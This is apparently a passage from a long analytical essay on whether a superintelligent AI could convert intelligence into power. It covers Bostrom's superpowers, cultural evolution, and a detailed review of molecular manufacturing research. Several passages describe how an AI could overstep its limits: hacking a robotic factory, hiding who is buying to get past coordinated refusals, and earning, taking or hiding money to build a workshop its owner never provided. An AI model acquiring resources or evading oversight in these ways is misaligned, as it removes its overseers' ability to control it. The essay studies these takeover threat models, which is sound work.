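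The dispute has continued through 2026. In October Narayanan discussed it on The Ezra Klein Show, in an episode called *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). In November the philosopher Dan Williams listed three claims that many AI safety researchers accept, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026): AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. The objection about power applies mainly to the third claim, because somebody can accept that superintelligent systems are coming and still expect factories, laws and habits to change slowly.

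Narayanan has also become more cautious about one part of the argument. The 2025 guide applied the framework even to an AI that improves itself. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from such self-improvement. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

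### What the critics answer

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It answers the point about measurement with a joke paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, so it is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can settle whether he was smarter than Einstein.

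This answers the first objection well. It doesn't answer the second, because a superintelligence could be vastly more intelligent than humans and still have no equipment.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to comparing an AI with a person helped by an AI. If the person always gets credit for what the AI contributes, no AI can ever outperform the assisted person, however good it becomes. The essay uses chess as an example. For years after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov maintained that a human and a computer playing together would beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless.

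Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess result but consider chess unusual because it rewards fast calculation so heavily. Even if chess is typical, the example is only about who finds the best moves. A human partner who adds nothing to the play can still close the laptop or refuse to make a move. A person may therefore keep power over an AI that beats them in every contest of skill, at least while the AI depends on that person to act.

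The same essay asks how people developed technology, if not through intelligence. Answering that requires looking at human history.

### Large brains without industry

In 2014 Bostrom attributed humanity's dominant position to a modest advantage in general intelligence over other animals, which let people develop language, technology and complex societies and build on the work of earlier generations. The debate between Gloor and Baumann in *Tool use and intelligence* began with a shorter version of this claim, that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. Baumann objected that the advantage comes from weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop.

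The dates support him. The oldest fossils with modern human traits are between 200,000 and 300,000 years old. For most of the time since then, stone tools changed extremely slowly, and even after the pace picked up about 50,000 years ago, a style could last a few thousand years. Industry has existed for about 250 years, roughly 0.1 percent of the whole period. That is about ten generations, far too few for genetic change to explain the difference between a hand axe and a steam engine.

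*What makes us smart* (2023), a review co-written by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, argues that human brilliance comes from cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that communities share and build up over generations, rather than from innate brainpower. Larger, more diverse and better connected groups innovate faster. What they learn also makes each member better at solving problems, because children pick up thinking tools such as counting systems and fractions. Some of what looks like people's raw ability is knowledge passed down to them.

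Apes have had at least as much time as humans, yet none has developed a technology like the steam engine. People have also raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by tools and language, and none of the chimpanzees learned engineering. A brain has to be able to absorb a culture before the culture can make it more capable. *The elephant in the room* (Osiurak and Reynaud, 2019) argues that the crucial difference is technical reasoning, the ability to understand how tools and materials work. On this account, imitation and teaching speed up the growth of technology but do not start it.

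A small calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a community has 1,000 people in each generation, each with a 1% chance of inventing a useful technique, and that every generation forgets a tenth of what it inherited. The community gains ten techniques per generation, so its stock stops growing when it also loses ten, at

(1,000 × 0.01) / 0.1 = 100 techniques.

If everyone were ten times as inventive, the stock of techniques would level off at 1,000. The same would happen with ten times as many people, or if only 1% were forgotten per generation. The factors multiply each other, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the total is due to intelligence alone. If inventiveness is zero, the stock is zero however large the community is. A lone person starting from nothing would need a hundred lifetimes, on average, to invent one technique, and a person ten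 times as inventive would still need ten.

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Magnus Vinding agrees that people do impressive things only because of their tools. He disputes the inference that he therefore considers differences in innate intelligence unimportant, because a tool can be indispensable without being the only thing that matters.

History is therefore evidence against forecasts in which a very intelligent mind quickly builds an advanced technology from nothing, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that starts with everything people have learned.

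### What an AI inherits

In the calculation above, an AI trained on the community's books would begin with all 100 techniques. Actual AI systems begin with a large part of humanity's written knowledge, more than any person could read in a lifetime. But much practical skill has never been written down. A furnace operator, for example, may learn from a colleague at the furnace to recognize a bad melt by its color.

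An AI can also be many workers at once. Patel argues that intelligence has its largest effects through groups. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick got little power from his inventiveness, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build a global empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and doesn't expect one AI to outthink everyone. A reader of his essay replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer memories between the copies.

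If an AI ran as 1,000 copies, each working at ten times human speed, it would do 10,000 years of human thinking every year. The research on culture suggests two qualifications. The copies would form a large and very well connected group but would lack diversity, and identical minds tend to make the same mistakes. They could partly avoid this by starting from different assumptions or training on different material. They would also finish thinking long before any slow experiments they had ordered were complete, so the extra thinking would be worth less in fields where the next step depends on the results.

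Copies also need computers. If 1,000 copies take 1,000 times as much hardware and electricity as one, somebody has to provide it. The AI's advantage in numbers therefore depends partly on the equipment it already has or can get, and access to equipment is itself a form of power.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains how an AI might turn skill into power. He identifies six strategically important tasks and calls an AI's ability at one of them a "cognitive superpower" if it greatly exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. The last column below, which is not from the book, lists what each superpower needs from people or systems that the AI may not control.

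| Superpower | What the AI excels at | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Access to its own code, and computers to run on |
| Strategizing | Planning toward distant goals against intelligent opponents | Somebody or something to carry out the plan |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | A listener with something to offer |
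| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | A connection to systems that have flaws |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies and ways to reach them | Laboratories, materials and builders |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Customers, and a way to hold and spend the money |

Bostrom thought that an AI with one of these superpowers could use it to gain others. The clearest case is intelligence amplification, because an AI that can improve its own mind can add whatever skills it lacks. Less directly, an AI that excels at strategy might get human programmers to choose it as the system to improve. Bostrom was not sure whether an AI could have some of the superpowers for long without gaining the rest. He could imagine an AI that designs molecular machines brilliantly but has no skill in other areas, though he thought that mastering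 technology research might require those other skills.

His claim is most plausible when the AI gains only skill. An AI that controls its own code and has spare computers could become better at persuasion without anybody's help, though it might need to practice on people. Getting equipment is different because the equipment already belongs to someone. Bostrom argued that in a world with modern civilization, an AI's first means of acting could be as simple as a screen for communicating with a human accomplice.

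By Bostrom's own account, an AI usually needs outside cooperation to take its first physical step. An AI trying to earn the money for a workshop can write software without leaving its computer, but a customer has to pay for the software, somebody with legal standing has to hold the money and sign a lease, a supplier has to ship the machines, and a technician has to install them. After that, the AI may be able to run the machines itself and use them to make more. Its need for cooperation shrinks as it gains machines that can repair and replace one another.

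Any of these people can refuse, but the AI doesn't need all of them. Suppose it approaches 20 suppliers and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or about 88%. If all 20 follow the advice of the same regulator, they will probably all give the same answer, and the chance falls back to 10%. A society that wants to withhold equipment from an AI therefore has to coordinate its refusals, which is difficult if the AI hides who is buying.

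Hacking is the only item on the list that can provide equipment without anyone's consent. An AI that broke into a robotic factory could use it immediately. It would still depend on other people to supply parts and electricity, and the owners could cut the power once they noticed.

### Persuasion and ordinary trade

Much of the debate about cooperation concerns persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit of persuasive ability to be at the human level. Someone who knew only a village of 100 people might take its best speaker for the limit of what is possible, but a city of a million would usually have a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this treats human ability as a matter of biology alone. They think it grows with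 people's tools, so the same AI that helps a persuader could also help the target see through the attempt.

Their answer works if the target has an equally good AI and consults it. In any case, an AI may be able to get its equipment without this kind of persuasion or any deception. A supplier who sells machines at the market price is acting in their own interest, and so is a company that gives a useful AI more computers to earn more money. An AI needs exceptional persuasive skill mainly when the other side knows the request is dangerous.

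Trade and persuasion also have to work on institutions, which can be slower than the people in them. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence to get around such bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat advanced AI as a magic solvent for human institutions. A very capable AI could find the official who can grant a permit and write an excellent application. But if the law requires a public hearing in six months, the application may have to wait unless the AI can get the law changed or its owner is willing to break it.

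### A castaway and a rich company

Two opposite extremes help test these arguments: a brilliant person with no tools, and a company with ordinary staff and vast capital.

In 1854, the US Navy lieutenant Isaac Strain led an expedition into the rainforest of Darien, in what is now Panama. The men started with ample supplies, were highly motivated and cooperated well, but they failed to master the basics of finding food in a forest where the Cuna people had prospered for centuries. Their human brains did not make up for their lack of the local culture.

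A castaway who knew everything in the world's libraries would do better than an ordinary one, though she would still be slow. Her knowledge would save her from trying methods that don't work, but to make one iron axe she would still have to find and dig ore, burn charcoal, build a furnace and bellows, and feed herself throughout. Vinding describes technological progress in general as a chain of this kind, in which better materials make it possible to harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and better materials. The castaway's case supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because even the greatest intelligence would give her little power while she was alone.

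If she had a radio, she could call a passing ship, offer the crew a share of the ore deposit she has found, and have steel tools within a week. The radio would make her far more powerful without making her more intelligent, because other people already have the equipment and want something she can offer. Most AI systems are in a similar position. They run in data centers, in daily contact with people who own machines and will pay for good advice. An AI in a locked room with nobody to talk to would be like her without the radio.

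A company with vast capital but ordinary staff can drain a flooded mine by buying the best pumps on the market and hiring engineers to install them, even if nobody on its board knows how. It can't buy a technology that nobody has invented. The banker Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest private citizen in the world at the time, died in 1836 of an infected abscess that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure today. He could have paid for research, but no researcher of the period was close to an antibiotic. A superintelligence would be most valuable to such a company when the company needs a new discovery.

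*AI is Not Normal Technology* observes that powerful people obtain more intelligence by hiring physicists, and that an AI could likewise hire people and other AIs. The exchange works in both directions, but the two sides don't necessarily gain equally. Trevithick's engine, for example, made other people rich. If an AI designs a profitable machine, the AI's owner may keep all the profit, leaving the AI with none of the power it created. To get a workshop, the AI would need its owner to provide one, or would need to earn, take or hide money of its own.

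Ownership may also become a formality. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* considers a future in which AI takes over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and questions whether such AI would still be "normal". The executive would have as much authority on paper as before, but to find out who has the power, one would have to see what happens when the two disagree. If the executive can overrule the AI and the company carries on, the AI is an adviser, but the right to overrule it may be worth very little if nobody in the company understands the business well enough to run it without the AI.

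Intelligence therefore directly supports the premise that the AI can work out how to build a technology. It supports the premise that the AI has the material means to build it mostly through other people, by giving the AI something to sell and a better idea of whom to approach. The AI still needs computers, electricity, tools, raw materials, and either permission to use them or a way to use them without it. It can get all of these without being liked or trusted if enough owners would rather have its money or advice than withhold their equipment.

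## Molecular manufacturing: what physics allows and what laboratories have done

A factory that could make almost any equipment, including more factories, would free an AI from depending on other people's machines. Molecular manufacturing is the best-known proposal for such a factory. Scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether it is physically possible, and for most of that time they had few relevant experiments. By late 2026 one laboratory could place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on a silicon crystal, but nobody had built even a simple molecular machine this way.

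### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described tiny "assemblers" that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, described the physical basis for a factory that could fit on a desk.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random. Chemists choose the ingredients, temperature and solvent so that most collisions lead to the product they want, but if a large molecule has fifty identical sites, they usually can't choose which one reacts. In Drexler's factory, a mechanical device would carry a reactive molecule to a particular site and press it there until a bond formed, a process called mechanosynthesis. The moving parts would be made of diamond or similarly stiff materials so that they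 bend very little. The smallest devices would build small parts, and larger devices would join these into bigger ones until the product was large enough to pick up. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who hoped to build such a factory, lists the inputs on its page *What is a Nanofactory?* as simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or acetylene, traces of a few other elements, electricity and cooling.

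Small machines can work quickly because their parts don't have far to travel. If the tip of a 10-centimeter arm moves at one meter per second, it can cover the arm's length 10 times a second. At the same speed, the tip of a 100-nanometer arm (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter) can cover that arm's length 10 million times a second. Drexler calculated that each device could carry out more than a million reactions per second and that a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Open Philanthropy lists both figures among his book's main claims, along with the claim that production systems could double their own capital in the same time.

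A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that places a million atoms per second places 10¹⁰ in 10,000 seconds, so the factory would need 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to place a kilogram of carbon in that time. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts the book's assembler arm at 4 million atoms. If those atoms were all carbon, 5 × 10¹⁵ arms would weigh about 0.4 grams. The arms would fit easily, but nobody could make so many one at a time, so the proposal relies on machines that can make more machines.

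### What living cells show

Living cells already contain programmable molecular machinery. The AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from this fact in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the specified order to make a protein. Different instructions produce different proteins, so bacteria and porcupines can use essentially the same machine. Some proteins help make other materials, such as bone and wood. Algae about a thousandth of a millimeter wide run on sunlight and can double their population in less than a day.

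Cells prove that physics allows programmable molecular machinery that makes more of itself, but they operate too differently from Drexler's version to prove that it would work. In a cell, random thermal motion in water brings many amino acids to the ribosome, which keeps those that match its instructions. Drexler's machines would work without water and move each molecule along a fixed path. Cells also don't control where every atom of a large product goes, so although each protein in a tree has a definite structure, no two trees have the same arrangement of atoms.

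Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution's failure to produce a diamond gear in billions of years is not strong evidence against molecular manufacturing, because evolution searches very poorly among possible designs. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3%, which is a lot for a single mutation, has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes an average of 768 generations when it does. Evolution also has great difficulty with designs that need several changes at once. If an advantage requires five genes and each is present in 10% of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the whole neck and back up, about 15 feet in all, because it took a direct route in fish and no series of individually useful mutations has straightened it. A molecular arm would be useless until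 it was complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if engineers could build it fairly easily.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers could build with stronger materials than proteins. Strong bonds join a protein's amino acids into a chain, but the forces that hold the folded chain in shape are at least ten times weaker. They think this helped evolution, because a small change to a loosely held protein often gives a slightly different protein that still works. A structure with strong bonds throughout is harder to change in small steps, but engineers could still use one because they can design the whole structure in advance.

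This explains why diamond machinery would be absent from nature even if it could work. The argument counters an objection to Drexler's designs but gives little evidence for them, because impossible machinery would be absent too. Weak bonds also have an advantage for manufacturing, because they make mistakes easier to undo. A molecule that binds loosely in the wrong place soon falls off, whereas a misplaced carbon atom with strong bonds stays until something pulls it out.

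### Fingers, enzymes and water

The most famous critic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. In a 2001 article quoted by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and there isn't room around the reaction site for enough fingers to control them all. He also argued that the fingers are themselves made of atoms, so whatever they carry may stick to them and not come off.

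*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers and instead position whole reactive molecules. The other atoms in a molecule stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbors, just as in any reaction in a flask. If an approach gives the wrong product, the engineer has to change the angle, the reactants or the surrounding groups of atoms, or choose a different product.

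Smalley then asked what would guide the reaction if fingers did not. He accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said they need water, and that a water-based system can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors by depositing them from vapors, and the factory would add control over where molecules react. Keeping reactive molecules apart until they are needed would also prevent most unwanted reactions.

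Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because the atoms have to move along a particular path through a many-dimensional space, and a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He expected the reactions that work reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

The objection about fingers fails against designs that don't use them. The claim about water was also too general, since much industrial chemistry is done without water. In a June 2004 letter, which the Foresight Institute reproduced under the title *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. Drexler cofounded the institute, so it was not a neutral party. Smalley's best point was his prediction of a short list of reactions, which neither he nor Drexler could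 settle by argument. A factory needs enough reliable reactions to make all its own parts, and only experiments or very good simulations can show whether enough of them exist.

### Heat, sticky surfaces and reactive tools

At room temperature every molecule is constantly shaking. The physicist Richard Jones raised this problem in the book *Soft Machines*, along with doubts about mechanosynthesis and the correction of errors. A standard formula shows how serious it is. If a tool behaves like a spring with stiffness *k*, thermal motion at absolute temperature *T* moves its tip off target by a typical distance of

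*x* = √(*k*_B*T* / *k*),

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter at room temperature, *x* is about 0.02 nanometers, well within Drexler's target of 0.1. For a floppy tool with a hundredth of that stiffness, it is about 0.2 nanometers, more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. Cooling the floppy tool to 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, brings the error back down to about 0.02. A machine can therefore be stiff or cold, and Drexler relied on stiffness so that his factory could work at ordinary temperatures.

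Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* deals rigorously with Jones's criticisms, though he accepts that real machines might be slower or weaker than the book suggests. The formula supports Drexler on positioning if someone can build a tool that stiff, but it doesn't show that the right bond will form once the tool is there.

Sticking is a problem for both moving parts and tools. Surfaces a few atoms apart attract each other strongly, and if they have unused bonds they may join permanently. Designers can reduce this risk by covering moving parts with hydrogen, which uses up those bonds. They can't do this to the working end of a tool, because it has to be reactive.

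Simulations by the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, showed how hard it is to make a tool release atoms where they are wanted. The group studied a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Bringing the pair into contact with the surface released about 3 electronvolts (a typical chemical bond has a strength of a few electronvolts), so that step would happen easily. Pulling the tool away took about 5. A machine can supply that energy, but pulling doesn't control whether the carbon stays on the surface or the tool, and in this case staying on the tool was the lower-energy outcome. In the simulated trials, the germanium version failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and the silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation by the group, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The earlier work also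 found that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, and that one could tear hydrogen atoms off another.

Smalley's worry about sticky fingers was therefore a real difficulty for at least one design. Other tools might avoid it, since a different atom at the tip can change which bond breaks. The physicist Philip Moriarty told Open Philanthropy in an interview that he expected molecular manufacturing to be feasible only with a limited range of materials. Drexler might agree, because his later work also covers only a limited range.

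### The 2006 assessment

In 2006 the US National Research Council devoted four pages to the proposal in a review that Congress had requested. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it didn't accept them as a reliable guide to what future factories could do. It wrote that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems.

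The committee also considered self-assembly, in which molecules in a liquid come together without being individually guided. It judged this feasible for simple materials but unlikely to be enough for complicated products, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. It recommended experiments that could test the abstract models, and the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes this recommendation with approval.

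A Royal Society report was more dismissive, as it found no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. Open Philanthropy thought the report was mostly about the free-moving assemblers proposed in 1986 and so may not apply to the later factory design. The American committee's view was more useful, because a calculation with no obvious mistake can still leave out the most important effect. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus about feasibility.

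### The diamond project

In 1990 researchers at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 kelvin. The xenon atoms only rested on the metal, so moving them did not require making or breaking strong bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group used purely mechanical force to lift single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back, at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important experiments in the field, because silicon atoms do form strong bonds with the surface.

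Freitas and Merkle wanted to do the same with carbon on diamond. By 2010 their Nanofactory Collaboration had 25 participants at 13 institutions, but it valued the participants' time and equipment at only about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. In 2007 it completed a computer study of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences that together were meant to make diamond, carbon nanotubes and the tools themselves. It planned for commercial nanofactories by 2030.

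Moriarty, who had been skeptical of the idea in an earlier debate, agreed to test it with about $3 million in funding over five years, beginning in 2008. He abandoned the diamond work after ten months. The first obstacle was imaging the diamond surface atom by atom, which is extremely hard and which only one group had ever managed on the surface in question. Without an image, an experimenter can't tell whether a carbon pair has arrived or where it is. Moriarty's team changed to silicon and used a tip to push surface atoms back and forth between two positions. By 2023 the collaboration had not placed any carbon atoms on diamond.

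The team never got far enough to test the reaction, so this isn't evidence that diamond mechanosynthesis is physically impossible. Years of theory had gone into choosing the best tool, but a practical problem with the microscope, which the calculations had missed, stopped the work.

### The inverted microscope

The successful experiments came from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle are among the many people who wrote its papers.

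A scanning tunneling microscope holds a sharp metal needle just above a surface and applies a voltage. A small electric current crosses the gap, and because the current changes steeply with distance, it reveals the bumps of individual atoms. To use the needle as a chemical tool, however, the experimenter also needs to know which atoms are at its tip. Experimenters usually don't know this, and touching the surface can rearrange those atoms.

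Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the roles of the probe and the surface. The moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat end, tens of nanometers across, which serves as the building site. Heating the probe to 1,200 °C gives it a clean crystal surface, and the team could repeat this at least a dozen times. Thousands of identical molecules stand on the silicon surface opposite, each tall and narrow enough to act as the needle. When the probe passes over one of them, the microscope produces an image of the probe's flat end.

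Each molecule has a rigid cage with three legs that attach to the surface. A germanium atom at the top of the cage holds a chain of two carbon atoms, capped by a protective iodine atom. A short rise in voltage removes the iodine and leaves a very reactive carbon end. After using that molecule, the team moves the probe to a fresh one, which it can use to inspect the result and carry out the next step.

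In the first experiment, the team used these molecules to remove single hydrogen atoms from the probe. They lined up a molecule with the chosen atom, set the voltage to zero, and brought the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometers, imaging the site after each attempt. The hydrogen is about 2 electronvolts more stable on the carbon than on the silicon, but at a distance an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts holds it in place. Moving the surfaces closer lowers the barrier until it disappears, and the hydrogen then transfers even in extreme cold. Barrera and colleagues succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

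### Placing carbon

In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms as well as removing them (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The team worked at 4 kelvin on silicon covered with hydrogen. They first used a voltage pulse to remove two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a groove in the surface, leaving two reactive silicon atoms. Then they removed the iodine cap from a molecule, switched off the voltage and pressed the pair of carbon atoms at the molecule's end toward the site. The outer carbon bonded to one of the silicon atoms. When they pulled back, the bond between the other carbon and the germanium broke, and the carbon pair tipped over and bonded to the second silicon atom, forming a bridge across the groove.

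The high yield is a little surprising. As the molecule retracts, either the germanium–carbon bond or the new silicon–carbon bond must break. The germanium–carbon bond is supposed to break, but calculations suggest it is, if anything, the stronger of the two, at 5.200 electronvolts against 5.139. It still broke nearly every time, partly because the hydrogen covering the prepared site leaves the carbon few other places to attach.

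The team also placed a second carbon pair on top of the first, which produced a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. They built two of these chains side by side in four steps.

| Intended result of the step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| One pair extended to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
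| The other pair extended as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four without a mistake is the product of their success rates, about 70%. One of the most common faults was the removal of a nearby hydrogen atom, which happened in 9 of the 351 attempts. The last step has a lower success rate partly because of crowding, since the carbon may bond to the finished chain next to it. Such crowding matters for building solid objects, where nearly every atom has close neighbors.

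The largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The single pairs remained unchanged for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

A third paper shows how much the results depend on the tool and the surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on silicon without the hydrogen covering. It deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom. The team could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row. They then designed a molecule for pulling out silicon, with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium atom to strengthen the upper bond. It succeeded in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper to maintain. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, making an L-shaped pit. When one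 step left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they picked it up with another molecule, which was a first, simple example of error correction.

All of this work comes from one company, which has filed patents on it and treats the data behind the third paper as proprietary. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from the cryonics organization Biostasis, concludes that the results strongly support Drexler's view that machines can direct chemical reactions by position, but it lists independent replication among the open questions. Biostasis has an interest in the technology because it hopes future molecular machines will repair frozen patients.

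For these reactions, that conclusion is right. The tools released the carbon they carried, they needed no fingers for individual atoms, and no water was present. However, Smalley's short list is still a limitation. CBN's papers cover removing hydrogen and silicon and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon pairs. According to Biostasis, CBN's next experiments will use carbon groups that include hydrogen. These are harder to place because their two ends differ, so they need the right orientation as well as the right position.

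### From eighteen atoms to a ribosome

A 93% success rate is excellent for a single reaction, but it isn't nearly enough for a machine. If a structure needs *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole structure comes out right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 93% this is

0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48 for ten steps, and 0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007 for a hundred,

or about 48% and 0.07%. A ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms. Placing that many two at a time would take 50,000 steps, and the chance of getting them all right at 93% would be around 1 in 10¹⁵⁷⁶. For even odds of a perfect result, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 72,000.

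Nobody has yet tested any of these reactions often enough to measure such a rate. Even after 100 successes in 100 attempts, we could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, because a tool that fails 3% of the time would still get through about one in 20 such runs without a failure.

Repair makes a large difference. The inverted microscope can inspect each step, so suppose the team finds every fault and can fix nine out of ten. The rate of lasting errors falls from 7% to 0.7%, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 0.07% to about 50%. That error rate is still far too high for the ribosome-sized object, which would have even odds of completion only if repairs failed on no more than about one fault in 5,000. Some faults may be very hard to repair, since a tool that can add a carbon pair can't necessarily remove a misplaced one.

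Another way to deal with errors is to build from small parts. A ten-step part comes out right about half the time, so each good one takes about two attempts on average. If a factory can test its parts and throw away the bad ones, making 5,000 good parts takes only about twice as many steps as it would with perfect reactions. The factory then has to join the parts, and the joints need to be very reliable or easy to test. Still, the total number of steps would rise roughly in proportion to the object's size, whereas it rises exponentially if the factory starts over after each error. Drexler also planned for spare devices to take over from broken ones.

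A useful machine need not be perfect either. Ribosomes insert a wrong amino acid roughly once in every few thousand, yet cells still function. The number of misplaced atoms a diamond gear could tolerate depends on where they are. One inside the gear might do no harm, but one on a tooth could make it stick.

The first machines may also be much smaller than a ribosome. *Nanosystems* roughly sketches an arm with millions of atoms, but Yudkowsky and Soares report that a later attempt to design a similar device atom by atom needed only 2,596. Nobody has built this device, which is three-dimensional, has moving parts, and contains 144 times as many atoms as the X.

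### Speed, cold and self-copying

The microscope performs its steps one at a time. If each step takes ten minutes, including imaging, a ribosome-sized object, which needs 50,000 steps, would take about 350 days of continuous work. A kilogram of carbon would take around 5 × 10²⁰ years, so even a million microscopes wouldn't help in practice. Much of the slowness comes from the large scanners that move the probe. According to a note in Rintamaki's review, a nanoscale arm wouldn't have this limit. That is true, but the arm would have to be built first.

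Tools are another bottleneck because, at present, each tool molecule can deposit its carbon only once. A factory would have to reload its tools millions of times a second without damaging them. The Nanofactory Collaboration's 2007 study included reactions for reloading, but only on a computer. A factory would also have to keep its many tools apart while they all worked in a very small space, because reactive tips can fuse with or damage one another.

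Low temperature makes the experiments easier by reducing vibration and keeping atoms where the team put them. The Biostasis commentary notes that a product can operate in conditions very different from those it was made in, as computer chips do, so cold production wouldn't rule out useful products. Fast production would take a lot of energy to cool, though. Assembling a kilogram of carbon in pairs takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ steps. If each released one electronvolt of heat, the total would be about 4 million joules, or 400 watts over 10,000 seconds. At room temperature, a fan could remove that heat. At 77 kelvin, even an ideal refrigerator would need about 1.2 kilowatts to remove it, and at 4 kelvin about 30 kilowatts. Real refrigerators need several times more. Chemical reactions often release more than one electronvolt, which would raise the heat and the cooling power in proportion. Fast production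 at 77 kelvin looks possible, but a factory at 4 kelvin would be very inefficient. Stiffer tools would allow a factory to run warmer.

Self-copying would bring the largest gains and is the furthest from anything in a laboratory. A factory that doubled itself every 10,000 seconds would grow from a millionth of a gram to a metric ton in 40 doublings, or about 4.6 days, as long as feedstock, power and cooling kept up. If each doubling took a month, the same growth would take more than three years. The time needed to build a large industry would therefore depend heavily on how fast real devices could copy themselves and how long it took to get the first one.

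A factory can grow this way only if it makes all its own parts or can easily get the rest. If it made everything except one component, it could grow only as fast as somebody supplied that component. CBN's equipment makes none of its own parts. Chemists synthesize the tool molecules in ordinary flasks, and technicians etch the probes with chip-industry methods. Rintamaki names five milestones on the way: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and a product large enough to see. Laboratories have reached the first and begun work on the second.

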